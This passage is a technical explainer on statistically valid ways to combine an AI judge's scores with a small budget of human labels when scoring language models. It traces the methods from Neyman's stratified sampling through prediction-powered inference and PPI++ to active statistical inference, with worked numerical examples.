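# Choosing which items humans label when an AI judge scores the rest

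## How an AI judge and a few human labels are combined to score a model

Scoring a language model usually means estimating what share of its answers to a large set of questions people would accept, or what mark people would give those answers on average. A human label is the mark a person gives to one answer, and it counts as the truth in the evaluation. Labels take time and money. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, note that collecting more than a few hundred can become quite costly. Many teams therefore use an AI judge, a second model that scores the answers in place of a human (some papers call it an autorater).

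Often a team has thousands of outputs, a judge score for each one, and a budget for a few hundred human labels. It wants to estimate the average score humans would give over all the outputs. Statistical methods can combine the judge scores and human labels into one estimate with a valid margin of error. In the basic version, the team uses uniform sampling, which gives every output the same chance of being labeled by a human. More elaborate designs use the judge's scores or confidence to decide which outputs humans should label. This choice matters partly because Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that under uniform sampling, a judge no more accurate than the evaluated model saves at most half of the human labels.

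### Why neither source is enough alone

The cheapest thing to do with a judge is to report the share of answers it passes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes this as common practice, often without any correction or interval. The trouble is easy to see when both judge and human give a yes or a no. Let θ be the true share of acceptable answers. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge passes an acceptable answer (its sensitivity) and q₀ the chance that it flags an unacceptable one (its specificity). On average the judge then passes a share of

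θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

of the answers. This equals θ at every value of θ only if the judge makes no errors. An imperfect judge can still be right about one particular model, if its wrong passes and wrong flags happen to cancel.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that passes 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. It overstates the accuracy of models whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for models above 75%. These error rates also imply that a true gap of ten points between two models would appear as six. Judging more answers narrows the confidence interval around the biased estimate but does not reduce the bias.

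The standard check on an interval is its coverage, which is how often it contains the true value over repeated sampling. A 95% interval should do so 95% of the time. In Lee and colleagues' simulation of this judge, with 1,000 test answers per run, the interval around the judge's raw average had coverage near zero except at a few values of θ.

A judge that agrees with humans on most answers can still misstate a model's average score. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge agrees with humans on a share r of answers, its average can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. A judge with 85% agreement could be off by 15 percentage points, and leading models often differ by only a few.

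A team also can't measure the judge's bias once and reuse the result for every model. Fiedler tested the judge Mistral Large on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject benchmark, and found that it graded Qwen 2.5 7B's answers far better than Gemma 3 12B's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Fiedler also found a case in which applying the judge's error rates on one model to the other gave a confident comparison that ranked the two models in the wrong order. It is safer to buy new human labels for each model, which makes the labeling budget more important.

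Averaging n uniformly sampled human labels, without the judge, gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of a model's score. Its variance is Var(Y)/n, where Y is the human label of a randomly chosen answer. The standard error is the square root of this variance, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For a model that is right half the time, 400 labels give a margin of about 4.9 percentage points, which is too wide to separate two models that differ by two points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

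### Correcting the judge's average

The judge can do most of the scoring, with the human labels used to measure its error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this approach, known as PPI, in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many machine predictions but few real measurements. Survey statisticians already knew PPI's estimator for an average as the difference estimator. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had proposed essentially the same correction for language evaluation in 2018, but Dorner and colleagues report that it improved data efficiency by only about 10% with the automatic metrics of that time.

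Write f for the judge's score, N for the number of outputs that only the judge has scored, and n for the number that a human has scored as well. The estimate is

(average of f over the N outputs) + (average of Y − f over the n labeled outputs).

The first term is off by the judge's bias. The second term estimates that bias with its sign reversed, since the average of Y − f over all outputs is exactly the true average minus the judge's average. The two errors cancel in expectation, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. The two terms come from separate samples, so their variances add:

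Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

The first part of the variance is small when there are thousands of judge scores. It is zero if the target is the average over one fixed pool and the judge has scored the whole pool, because the judge's average then has no sampling error. That leaves Var(Y − f)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for human labels alone. With a good judge, the differences Y − f are small and vary little, so the interval is narrower. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the interval's coverage is at least the nominal level as both samples grow, without assuming anything about how the predictions were made.

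The proof relies on the labeled outputs being a fair sample of the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the correction becomes biased when the share of acceptable answers in the labeled set differs from the share in the set under evaluation, as can happen when a team reuses an old labeled collection. Drawing the labeled items at random from the pool being scored avoids this problem, but a team that deliberately chooses which items to label must reweight the labels to correct for how it chose them.

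Lee and colleagues prefer a different correction, an old one from medical testing. They estimate q₁ and q₀ from the labeled answers, then solve for θ in the formula for the judge's pass rate. The estimate remains valid when the share of acceptable answers changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. But it has higher variance, because solving for θ means dividing by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is close to zero for a weak judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples its variance is always higher than PPI's unless the judge is perfect. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two models, and their correction did not have lower variance than the plain average of the same number of human labels with any of them. It did have lower variance on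 AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. When the labeled answers are chosen at random from a single pool, PPI looks like the better starting point.

The method has since been used in production systems. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where people label individual documents but the metric is calculated for a whole query, and evaluates it on a public benchmark and in a live A/B test.

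### How much weight to put on the judge

Plain PPI can do worse than ignoring the judge. Expanding the variance of the difference shows why:

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2·Cov(Y, f).

The correction helps only if the covariance between human and judge scores is more than half the variance of the judge's scores. Below that, subtracting the judge's scores adds more noise than it removes.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a weight λ on the judge:

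(average of Y over the labeled outputs) + λ·(average of f over the N outputs − average of f over the labeled outputs).

Setting λ to 0 gives the plain human average, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. The term in brackets has an average of zero, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. It works as an adjustment for luck in the draw: if the labeled answers happen to score higher with the judge than the rest do, the sample was probably a little too easy, and the formula moves the human average down. The variance is a quadratic in λ, and its minimum lies at

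λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N)·Var(f)).

In practice the team computes λ from the covariance and variance in its own data. Because λ then depends on the same labels as the estimate, the estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only in large samples. In large samples it is also never worse than an estimate from human labels alone. For yes/no scores with many judged outputs, Chen and colleagues show that the best λ is the human acceptance rate among the answers the judge passes minus the rate among those it flags. They also prove that no other well-behaved estimator built from yes/no judge scores and randomly placed labels has lower variance in large samples.

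*PPI++* illustrates the effect of the weight λ with a simulation in which the human scores have variance 1 and the judge's score is the human score plus random noise. When the noise has standard deviation 0.1, the best λ is close to 1, so the tuned version behaves much like plain PPI, and both have far less variance than human labels alone. When the standard deviation is 1, the formulas above give plain PPI the same variance as human labels alone, while the tuned version, with a λ of one half, has half that variance. When it is 2, plain PPI has four times the variance of human labels alone, while the tuned version has 20% less than human labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues observed this pattern in their simulated intervals, where the tuned version was essentially never worse than plain PPI or human labels alone.

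The natural measure of success is the label-savings factor, which Dorner and colleagues call the sample efficiency factor. It is the variance of the plain average of uniformly sampled human labels divided by the variance of the method in question, with the same number of labels. Since variance falls in proportion to the number of labels, a factor of 2 means that half the labels suffice. For PPI++ with an unlimited supply of judge scores the factor is

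1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores. Agreement does not enter the formula. Suppose the evaluated model is right 90% of the time and a "judge" passes a random 90% of its answers without reading them. It agrees with the humans on 82% of answers and its average is exactly right, but ρ is zero and it saves no labels at all, because the team cannot know that the average is right without checking.

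Experiments on real votes support the coverage guarantee more clearly than the claim that a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Chen and colleagues took between 414 and 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and treated a random 10% of the votes as the human labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the coverage of the 90% interval around the judge's raw average fell to 0% in several cases, including with both judges on one pair. Coverage with PPI++ stayed close to 90% throughout, and its intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, against 0.35 to 0.44 for plain PPI. However, they did not include the plain average of the human labels in the comparison. With 41 to 49 labels and win rates near one half, a textbook 90% interval for that average would be roughly 0.23 to 0.26 wide, which is narrower than the PPI++ intervals. The judges were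 weak, and the experiment provides no evidence that they saved any labels.

### A running example

Suppose a team has 10,000 answers from the evaluated model, and humans would accept 90% of them. The judge passes 8,000 answers, all correct, and flags the other 2,000, half of which are correct.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Judge flags | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
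| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The judge grades 9,000 of the 10,000 answers correctly, so its accuracy is 90%, the same as the model's. But its raw average puts the model's accuracy at 80%, which is ten points too low.

The team can collect at most 400 human labels. If it samples answers uniformly and ignores the judge, the variance of a single label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error is then the square root of 0.09/400, or 1.5 points, and the 95% interval is about plus or minus 2.9 points. This example ignores the finite-pool correction, which would make every margin about 2% narrower because the 400 answers come from a pool of only 10,000.

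Plain PPI removes the ten-point bias but does not improve on that margin. The difference Y − f is 1 for the 1,000 correct answers that the judge flagged and 0 for all the others, so its variance is again 0.09. With PPI++, λ is one half because humans accept 100% of the passed answers and 50% of the flagged ones. This lowers the variance per label to 0.05 and the margin to about 2.2 points. The label-savings factor is 0.09/0.05 = 1.8, so the 400 labels give the same precision as 720 labels used without the judge.

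Reweighting the judge's scores can do no more here while the answers to label are chosen at random. About 320 of the 400 labels go to answers the judge passed, and humans mark all of them correct. The other 80 or so go to answers the judge flagged, which humans are equally likely to mark correct or incorrect. The team doesn't know this in advance, so it needs to label some of the passed answers to find out whether the judge is reliable there, but it may not need to put 80% of its labels on them.

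## Stratified and weighted sampling before AI judges, 1934 to 2023

Survey statisticians faced the same budgeting problem decades before AI judges existed. A census office may know every family's address and size but have money to interview only a few families. These known facts serve the same purpose as an AI judge's scores because they cost little, cover every family, and are related to what an interview would find.

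### Sampling within groups

Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, called strata, before any labeling, then draws a set number of items at random from each. The estimate is the average of the strata's mean human labels, weighted by each stratum's share of the pool. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, call this the stratified human mean. The judge's scores affect only the grouping, and the means use only human labels. The estimate is unbiased for any division of the labels fixed in advance, as long as every stratum gets some, so a team can label flagged answers far more heavily than passed ones.

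The theory goes back to Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). At the time, many statisticians thought a deliberately chosen sample was as good as a random one. Gini and Galvani had chosen 29 of Italy's 214 districts from the 1921 census so that the sample's averages on known characteristics matched the national ones. Neyman showed that their estimate was generally biased unless the quantity being estimated varied linearly with those characteristics. When he plotted income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, the relationship was far from linear. Random sampling within strata doesn't require this assumption. Useless strata reduce precision but don't introduce bias, much like a poor judge in prediction-powered inference (PPI).

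The statistician A. L. Bowley, whose account of stratified sampling Neyman extended, had considered only proportional allocation, which divides the labels among strata according to their size. Neyman looked for the division with the smallest variance. Let σ be the standard deviation of the human labels within a stratum and n_h the number of labels that stratum h receives, with n labels in total. Leaving out the finite-pool correction, the variance of the estimate is

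Σ w²σ²/n_h.

Write A for the sum of wσ over all strata. Multiplying out the square below confirms that

Σ w²σ²/n_h = A²/n + Σ n_h·(wσ/n_h − A/n)².

The term A²/n is the same for every division of the labels. The other term is a sum of squares, so its minimum is zero, and it reaches zero when wσ/n_h equals A/n in every stratum. That gives

n_h = n·wσ/A.

This is Neyman allocation, and Neyman proved it with a similar rearrangement. A stratum gets more labels if it is large or if the human labels in it vary a lot. *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* gives a version for labels of unequal cost, which also divides each stratum's share by the square root of its cost per label. A stratum whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many labels as an otherwise identical stratum.

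Tschuprow published the rule in 1923, before Neyman, but Fienberg and Tanur (1995) credit Neyman's 1934 paper with a pivotal role in turning the mathematics into plans for real surveys.

### What allocation does in the running example

The judge's verdicts split the answers into two natural strata. The 8,000 passed answers have w = 0.8 and σ = 0, because all are correct. The 2,000 flagged answers have w = 0.2 and σ = 0.5.

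Proportional allocation sends 320 labels to the passed answers and 80 to the flagged ones. The variance of the estimate is then 0.2² × 0.25/80, which gives a margin of about plus or minus 2.2 points, down from 2.9 for uniform sampling without the judge. PPI++ reached the same margin. A single label has a variance of 0.09, of which 0.04 comes from the gap between the two strata's averages and 0.05 from differences among the flagged answers. Proportional allocation removes the 0.04 by fixing how many answers of each kind enter the sample. PPI++ removes it after sampling, by correcting for any difference between the share of flagged answers in the sample and in the full set.

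Neyman allocation also reduces the sampling error that comes from the 0.05 within-group variance. Because wσ is zero for the passed answers, all 400 labels go to the flagged ones. The variance falls to 0.2² × 0.25/400 and the margin to about 1.0 point. The sample now covers a fifth of the flagged answers, so the finite-pool correction would lower the margin to about 0.9. The label-savings factor is 9, compared with 1.8 for proportional allocation.

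That figure depends on knowledge the team doesn't have. Giving a stratum no labels is safe only if the team already knows that all its items share one value and what that value is. If 5% of the passed answers are wrong, the standard deviation in that stratum is 0.22 rather than 0. Because the stratum is so large, Neyman allocation would then give it 254 of the 400 labels instead of none. The margins below are 1.96 true standard errors, in percentage points.

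| Labels on passed answers | Labels on flagged answers | Margin if all passed answers are correct | Margin if 5% of passed answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 80 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 254 | 146 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 380 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| 0 | 400 | 1.0 | 1.0, around an estimate 4 points too high |

Without labels on the passed answers, a team could not detect the four-point error from its data. Labeling just 20 of them removes the bias but may not reveal the problem. In about 36% of samples, all 20 answers would be correct, and a team that computed its margin of error from the labels would report 1.0 point instead of 7.7.

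Neyman recognized both dangers. For a survey of Polish workers, he advised against skipping areas where only 5% of people were workers in favor of areas where 60% were, because the sparse areas might hold just as many workers in total, living in quite different family conditions. He also warned that a wrong allocation can have a higher variance than a proportional one, as in the third row of the table, and he recommended proportional allocation when little is known about the strata in advance.

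### Weighting items by their chance of selection

Within a stratum, every item has the same chance of getting a label. A team might prefer to set a separate chance for each answer, for instance a higher one where the judge is less sure. Horvitz and Thompson showed in 1952 how to keep the estimate unbiased in that case. Let π be an answer's inclusion probability, the known chance that it goes to a human. The estimate of the average over N answers is

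(1/N) × the sum of Y/π over the labeled answers.

An item with a one-in-four chance of being labeled counts four times when it is chosen, which makes up for the three times in four when it isn't. Stratified sampling is the special case in which an item's chance of being labeled, π, is the number of labels in its stratum divided by the number of items there.

For example, humans would score three answers 8, 4 and 3, for a true average of 5, but the budget allows only one label. The answers have selection probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, respectively.

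| Human mark | Chance of selection | Estimate if selected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/2 | 8 ÷ 1/2 ÷ 3 = 5.33 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 4 ÷ 1/4 ÷ 3 = 5.33 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3 ÷ 1/4 ÷ 3 = 4.00 |

Averaged over repeated draws, the estimate is exactly 5. Without the weights it would average 5.75, because the best answer is drawn more often than the others. The variance is 0.33, against 4.67 for a uniform draw, because the chances are roughly proportional to the marks. If they were exactly proportional (8/15, 4/15 and 3/15), every draw would give 5.

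If the chances are instead 0.74, 0.01 and 0.25, the three estimates become 3.6, 133 and 4. They still average 5, but the estimate is too low 99 times in 100 and far too high the other time, and the variance rises to about 166. The same can happen in a realistic pool of 10,000 answers, where one with an inclusion probability of 0.001 has a weight of 1,000. If it is sampled and a human accepts it, that label alone adds ten percentage points to the model's estimated accuracy.

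### From surveys to classifiers

Machine-learning researchers used these ideas to measure the error rate of trained classifiers. Some stratified the test items by the classifier's confidence, an approach that *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) traces back to 2010. *Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) gave each item its own chance of selection. Its method draws items from the pool with replacement, weights each item's error by the inverse of its chance of selection, and divides the total by the sum of the weights. Dividing by this sum introduces a small bias that disappears in large samples.

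They then derived the chances that minimize the variance. For right-or-wrong answers, the chance should be proportional to

√((1 − 2R)(1 − p) + R²),

where p is the probability that the classifier's prediction is correct and R is its overall error rate. Nobody knows these values before labeling, so Sawade and colleagues took both from the classifier's own stated probabilities. If R is 0.1, an item on which the classifier is 50% sure is about 6.4 times as likely to get a label as one on which it is certain. Even the certain item keeps some chance of selection.

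Their main test used a spam filter trained on emails received up to February 2008 and applied to later ones. With 70 labels chosen this way, the estimated error rate was about as accurate as with 200 uniformly sampled labels. But the method did worse than uniform sampling for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that made several mistakes with extreme confidence. The method rarely selected those mistakes, and each one it did select carried a large weight.

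Sawade and colleagues also found that their intervals were narrower than those from uniform sampling and had coverage closer to the nominal level, though coverage still fell short with both designs. Small samples often contained no errors, which shrank the interval to a single point. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer extended the approach to another measure of classifier quality in *Active Estimation of F-Measures* (2010), and to the difference between two models in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*.

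A team that chooses its items one after another, using what earlier labels have shown, needs different weights. An item that already has a label can't come up again, so the chances shift at each step, and weighting by 1/q alone, where q is the chance of selection at that step, leaves a bias. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that remove it. If the team will label M of N items, the m-th label gets the weight

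1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1).

At that step N − m + 1 items remain, so a uniform draw picks each with probability q = 1/(N − m + 1), and the weight is 1. Items with a higher q get a lower weight. If the team labels the whole pool, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the plain average.

The correction fails for items that could never be selected. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimated error rate is then too low by exactly the number of errors on those items divided by N. In the running example, 400 wrong answers among the 8,000 that passed would account for the four-point error in the table. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing items uniformly at random a small fraction of the time, so that every item can be selected.

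Kossen and colleagues combined these weights with a better estimate of where the errors lie. Their method, active testing, selects items with probability proportional to their expected loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. They estimate this loss with a second model, the surrogate, which they can retrain as labels arrive. The second model matters because a classifier's own probabilities give little warning of its confident mistakes. For an image classifier trained on only 250 examples from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, selecting items by the classifier's own uncertainty did worse than uniform sampling. The best surrogate they tried was a random forest, a quite different kind of model that needs less computation.

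With normal amounts of training data and a group of neural networks as the surrogate, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has more categories. These figures compare median squared errors over 1,000 random test sets. The median barely reflects the occasional run that a single heavily weighted label ruins, so the average saving could be smaller. Kossen and colleagues limited the weights by giving every item a minimum chance of selection. The savings also leave out the cost of training the surrogate. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes ignoring all costs except labeling as typical in this field.

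### Estimating a score is not training a model

The better-known active learning methods also choose which items humans label, but they do so to train a better model, and their selection rules don't carry over to evaluation. Popular rules avoid items with inherently noisy labels because those labels do little to improve the model. An evaluation has to include these items because their noise is part of the uncertainty about the average. Kossen and colleagues found that a standard active-learning rule, which considers only uncertainty that more data could reduce, gave less accurate estimates of the loss than simply selecting items by the model's uncertainty.

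Bias also has different consequences in training and evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting it improved training for simple models such as linear regression, but could be useless or harmful for neural networks trained on little data, where the bias partly offsets overfitting. Bias in an estimate of a model's score has no such benefit. Labels collected to improve a model therefore make a poor test set unless the team recorded the selection probabilities and reweights the results. In one experiment, Sawade and colleagues used separate labels for the two purposes, training a spam filter on 120 and evaluating it on another 100. When they chose the 100 evaluation items actively, the estimated error rate was off by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for uniform sampling.

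### Why the savings in language evaluation were small

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, by contrast, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) evaluated generated text by sampling human labels uniformly and correcting their average with an automatic score, as PPI++ later did. The scores came mainly from metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an output shares with a reference text. They collected 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions. The correction reduced the number of labels needed by only 7% to 13%, depending on the task and system.

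They traced this to two causes. The metrics were poor guides to individual outputs, with a correlation of only 0.31 between ROUGE and human judgment for one question-answering system. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 56% were correct but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE, often because they were worded differently from the reference. The human judgments were noisy too, since annotators often disagreed about the same output. Let γ be the variance between annotators on the same output divided by the variance of the true quality across outputs. The label-savings factor is then

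(1 + γ)/(1 − ρ² + γ),

where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average human judgment. With γ = 0 this is the 1/(1 − ρ²) of PPI++, and a correlation of 0.31 gives 1.11. In the question-answering data γ was about 0.95, which lowers the factor to 1.05.

Chaganty and colleagues estimated that removing annotator noise would raise the factor to between 1.4 and 1.7 with the same metrics, and that a perfect metric would raise it to between 2.4 and 7.3 with the same noise. Having annotators edit a summary until it was acceptable, instead of rating it on a scale, reduced γ, the measure of annotator noise, to about a third of its previous value.

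Chaganty and colleagues proved that no other unbiased estimator using the same metric and uniformly sampled labels has a lower worst-case variance. A better formula therefore could not make up for the weak metrics, but the proof does not rule out gains from choosing which outputs to label. They also suggested that calibrated confidence estimates for the metric might allow more adaptive sampling.

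## Labeling the items where the judge is least certain, 2024

Chaganty and colleagues suggested using a metric's confidence to guide sampling. Six years later, *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) presented a general method for doing so. The method combines PPI's correction with Horvitz and Thompson's weights, and is more likely to send an item to a human when a predictive model is less certain about it. It works with any predictive model. The explanation below assumes an AI judge, although the original experiments used other kinds of predictor.

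### The procedure

A team has N answers and can afford n human labels on average. It proceeds as follows.

1. The judge scores every answer. Call the score f.
2. The team gives every answer an uncertainty score u, a number meant to predict how far f is from the human label.
3. It sets each answer's inclusion probability π to n·u divided by the sum of u over all N answers, so that the probabilities add up to n.
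4. It makes a separate random draw for each answer and sends the answer to a human with probability π.
5. It averages the judge's scores over all N answers and corrects this average with the errors found on the labeled ones, each weighted by 1/π.
6. It computes a confidence interval from the spread of the individual terms in that average.

The estimate in step 5 is

(1/N) × the sum over all N answers of [f + (Y − f)·ξ/π],

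where Y is the human label and ξ is 1 if a human labeled the answer and 0 otherwise. Statisticians who work on missing data know this as augmented inverse propensity weighting.

Suppose the judge gives a 1 to an answer that humans would mark 0, and the answer has a one-in-ten chance of being labeled. Nine times in ten nobody labels it, and its term in the sum is 1. One time in ten a human labels it, and the term is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9. On average the term is 0, the correct label. The same holds for every answer with a positive chance π of being labeled, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge's scores or the uncertainty scores are.

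The interval extends 1.96·s/√N to either side of the estimate, where s is the standard deviation of the N terms. Zrnic and Candès prove that its coverage approaches 95% as the pool and the budget grow together. Because the draws are independent, the number of labels varies around the budget, with a standard deviation of at most 20 for a budget of 400.

The variance of the estimate is

(1/N) × (Var(Y) + E[(Y − f)²·(1/π − 1)]).

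As in PPI, the first part, here Var(Y)/N, drops out if the target is the average over one fixed pool. The other part comes from leaving items unlabeled and becomes large if the judge makes big errors on items with a small π.

Setting π to n/N for every answer nearly gives back PPI, because each labeled error then has the same weight and the correction is the sum of those errors divided by n. Because n is the planned number of labels rather than the actual number, the variance depends on the average squared error instead of the variance of the errors. In the running example these are 0.10 and 0.09, and the gap grows with the size of the judge's bias.

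### The best probabilities

Only E[(Y − f)²/π] depends on how the team sets the probabilities. Let e be the square root of the expected squared error on an item, given everything the team can see before labeling it. The task is to make the sum of e²/π as small as possible while the probabilities add up to n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ e²/π) × (Σ π) ≥ (Σ e)²,

and the two sides are equal only when π is proportional to e. The best choice is therefore

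π = n·e/Σe,

provided that no probability exceeds 1. This is Neyman allocation with every item as its own stratum and e in place of the standard deviation.

The inequality also gives the size of the possible gain. If n is small compared with N, the ratio of the variance under uniform sampling to the variance under the best probabilities is the mean of e² divided by the square of the mean of e. If the judge is equally unreliable on every item, this ratio is 1 and choosing items gains nothing. If e is 0.1 on half the items and 0.5 on the other half, the ratio is 1.44.

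Nobody knows e in advance. For numerical outcomes, Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past labeled data to predict the size of the first model's error. For categories, they use the classifier's own probabilities. In the yes/no case, let p be the stated probability of a yes, and let f be the more likely answer. Their uncertainty score is then

2·min(p, 1 − p).

This differs from the best rule by a square root. If p is accurate, the verdict f is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). A wrong verdict has a squared error of 1, so e is the square root of min(p, 1 − p). The table compares the two rules, scaled so that an item with p = 0.5 has the value 1.

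| Stated probability p | Chance of a label under the score | Best chance of a label | How far the score falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.2 times too low |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 7.1 times too low |

The mismatch probably comes from treating u as a guess at the absolute error |Y − f|, as Zrnic and Candès describe it. For numerical outcomes, the average absolute error and the square root of the average squared error are often roughly proportional, so the choice between them matters little. For yes/no verdicts, the absolute error equals the squared error, so using its average leaves out the square root. This keeps the items in the same order but makes their chances of being labeled far more unequal than they should be.

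When π is proportional to e² instead of e, the ratio e²/π is the same for every item, and the sum of these ratios is the same as under uniform sampling. If the judge's probabilities were perfectly accurate, sampling by this score alone would therefore be no better than uniform sampling. The extra weight on the few errors found among easy items offsets the benefit of labeling fewer of them.

A team can also use the probability p as f, instead of the verdict. The expected squared error is then p(1 − p), and the best chance of labeling an item is proportional to the square root of that error. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists this square root as an alternative motivated by Neyman allocation, but its experiments use 2·min(p, 1 − p).

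### Mixing with uniform sampling

Zrnic and Candès do not recommend using the score alone. Their stated worry is the problem that Sawade and colleagues had with naive Bayes, whose confident mistakes carried enormous weights when they were drawn. They therefore mix the probabilities with uniform ones,

(1 − τ)·π + τ·n/N,

where τ is between 0 and 1. Every item keeps a chance of at least τ·n/N, so no error can have more than 1/τ times the weight it would have under uniform sampling. With τ at one half, the most a bad uncertainty score can do is roughly double the variance that comes from unlabeled items.

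Mixing also makes up for much of the missing square root, because it makes the confident items more likely to be labeled. Suppose, in the version of the running example where 5% of the passed answers are wrong, that the judge's probabilities are accurate, at 0.95 for each passed answer and 0.5 for each flagged one, and the budget is still 400. Human labels alone give a margin of 3.4 percentage points. The margins below leave out the finite-pool correction, as before.

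| How the team sets the chances | Expected labels on passed answers | Expected labels on flagged answers | Margin if f is the verdict | Margin if f is the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 320 | 80 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Score alone | 114 | 286 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Half score, half uniform | 217 | 183 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Best for verdicts | 223 | 177 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The half-and-half mixture is almost as good as the best rule. But replacing the judge's verdict with its probability helps more than any choice of items, and it doesn't change which items humans label. The verdict on a flagged answer is 0, although half of those answers are correct, so the correction has to make up a large gap every time. With verdicts, even the best labeling probabilities leave a wider margin than a plain stratified human mean with proportional allocation, whose margin was 2.9 on the same data.

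A team with past labeled data can try different values of τ and keep the one with the lowest estimated variance. Zrnic and Candès did this in one experiment. In three others they set τ to 0.5, and in another they set it to 0.001 because the error-predicting model rarely gave very small values. Li, Zrnic and Candès later noted in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) that a default value is not guaranteed to beat uniform sampling. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) replaces the mixture with a fitted curve.

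### Labeling all at once or in sequence

The procedure above is the batch version, in which the team fixes the judge and all the probabilities before any human sees an item. It suits an evaluation with a ready-made judge and annotators working in parallel.

In the sequential version, the team goes through the items one at a time and can retrain the predictive model on the labels collected so far. The model and probability used for an item may depend on earlier labels but not on the item's own label. Each term in the sum therefore has the correct average given the earlier steps, which is enough for a central limit theorem for dependent data. The interval is valid in large samples if the model and the sampling rule gradually stabilize. It applies at the end of a planned pass through the pool. A team that wants to stop whenever the interval looks narrow enough needs intervals designed for early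 stopping.

In the sequential version, Zrnic and Candès also spread the label budget evenly over the pool, so that after a tenth of the items the team should have used about a tenth of the labels. They cap each item's chance of being labeled according to how many labels are left under this schedule. If the model's uncertainty scores were low throughout, labels would go unused, so at regular intervals the procedure ignores the scores and uses up the labels the schedule has allowed so far.

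In the sequential version, an item skipped early can't be labeled later, even if the retrained model turns out to be unsure about it. This restriction is unnecessary in an evaluation, where the whole pool is usually available from the start. Wu and colleagues remove it by drawing each new item from all those still unlabeled. On eight datasets, this was more efficient than the sequential version in most settings, though it did not always beat PPI or uniform sampling of human labels.

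### How much of the saving comes from selection

Zrnic and Candès tested the batch version on three sources of data for which all the true labels were available. They hid the labels, ran each method 1,000 times at a range of budgets, and compared the widths of 90% intervals. The two baselines both sampled items uniformly. One used only human labels (or their equivalent), and the other, PPI, also used the same predictions as the batch version. Coverage was close to 90% for all methods.

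The first dataset was a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election. The goal was to estimate the shares of respondents who approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's political messaging. XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees, predicted each person's answer from background facts such as age, education and party affiliation. Active inference needed over 85% fewer labels than using human answers alone for Biden and over 70% fewer for Trump, but only about 25% fewer than PPI in both cases.

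The second dataset was the 2019 American Community Survey for California. The target was the age coefficient in a linear regression of income on age and sex. One XGBoost model predicted income, and another predicted the size of the first model's error. Active inference used about 80% fewer labels than survey responses alone and over 60% fewer than PPI.

The third dataset concerned proteins. The target was an odds ratio that measures how strongly phosphorylation, a chemical modification, is associated with a lack of fixed structure in part of the protein. Laboratory measurements of structure are expensive, so the predictions came from AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. The savings were over 75% compared with measurements alone and 20% to 25% compared with PPI.

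The paper's headline claim of savings above 80% thus combines two effects. Dividing one saving by the other separates them. The table shows how many labels are needed to match 100 labels used without predictions. These numbers are approximate because they come from the rounded savings above.

| Target | PPI (correction only) | Active inference (correction and selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | 20 | 15 |
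| Approval of Trump's messaging | 40 | 30 |
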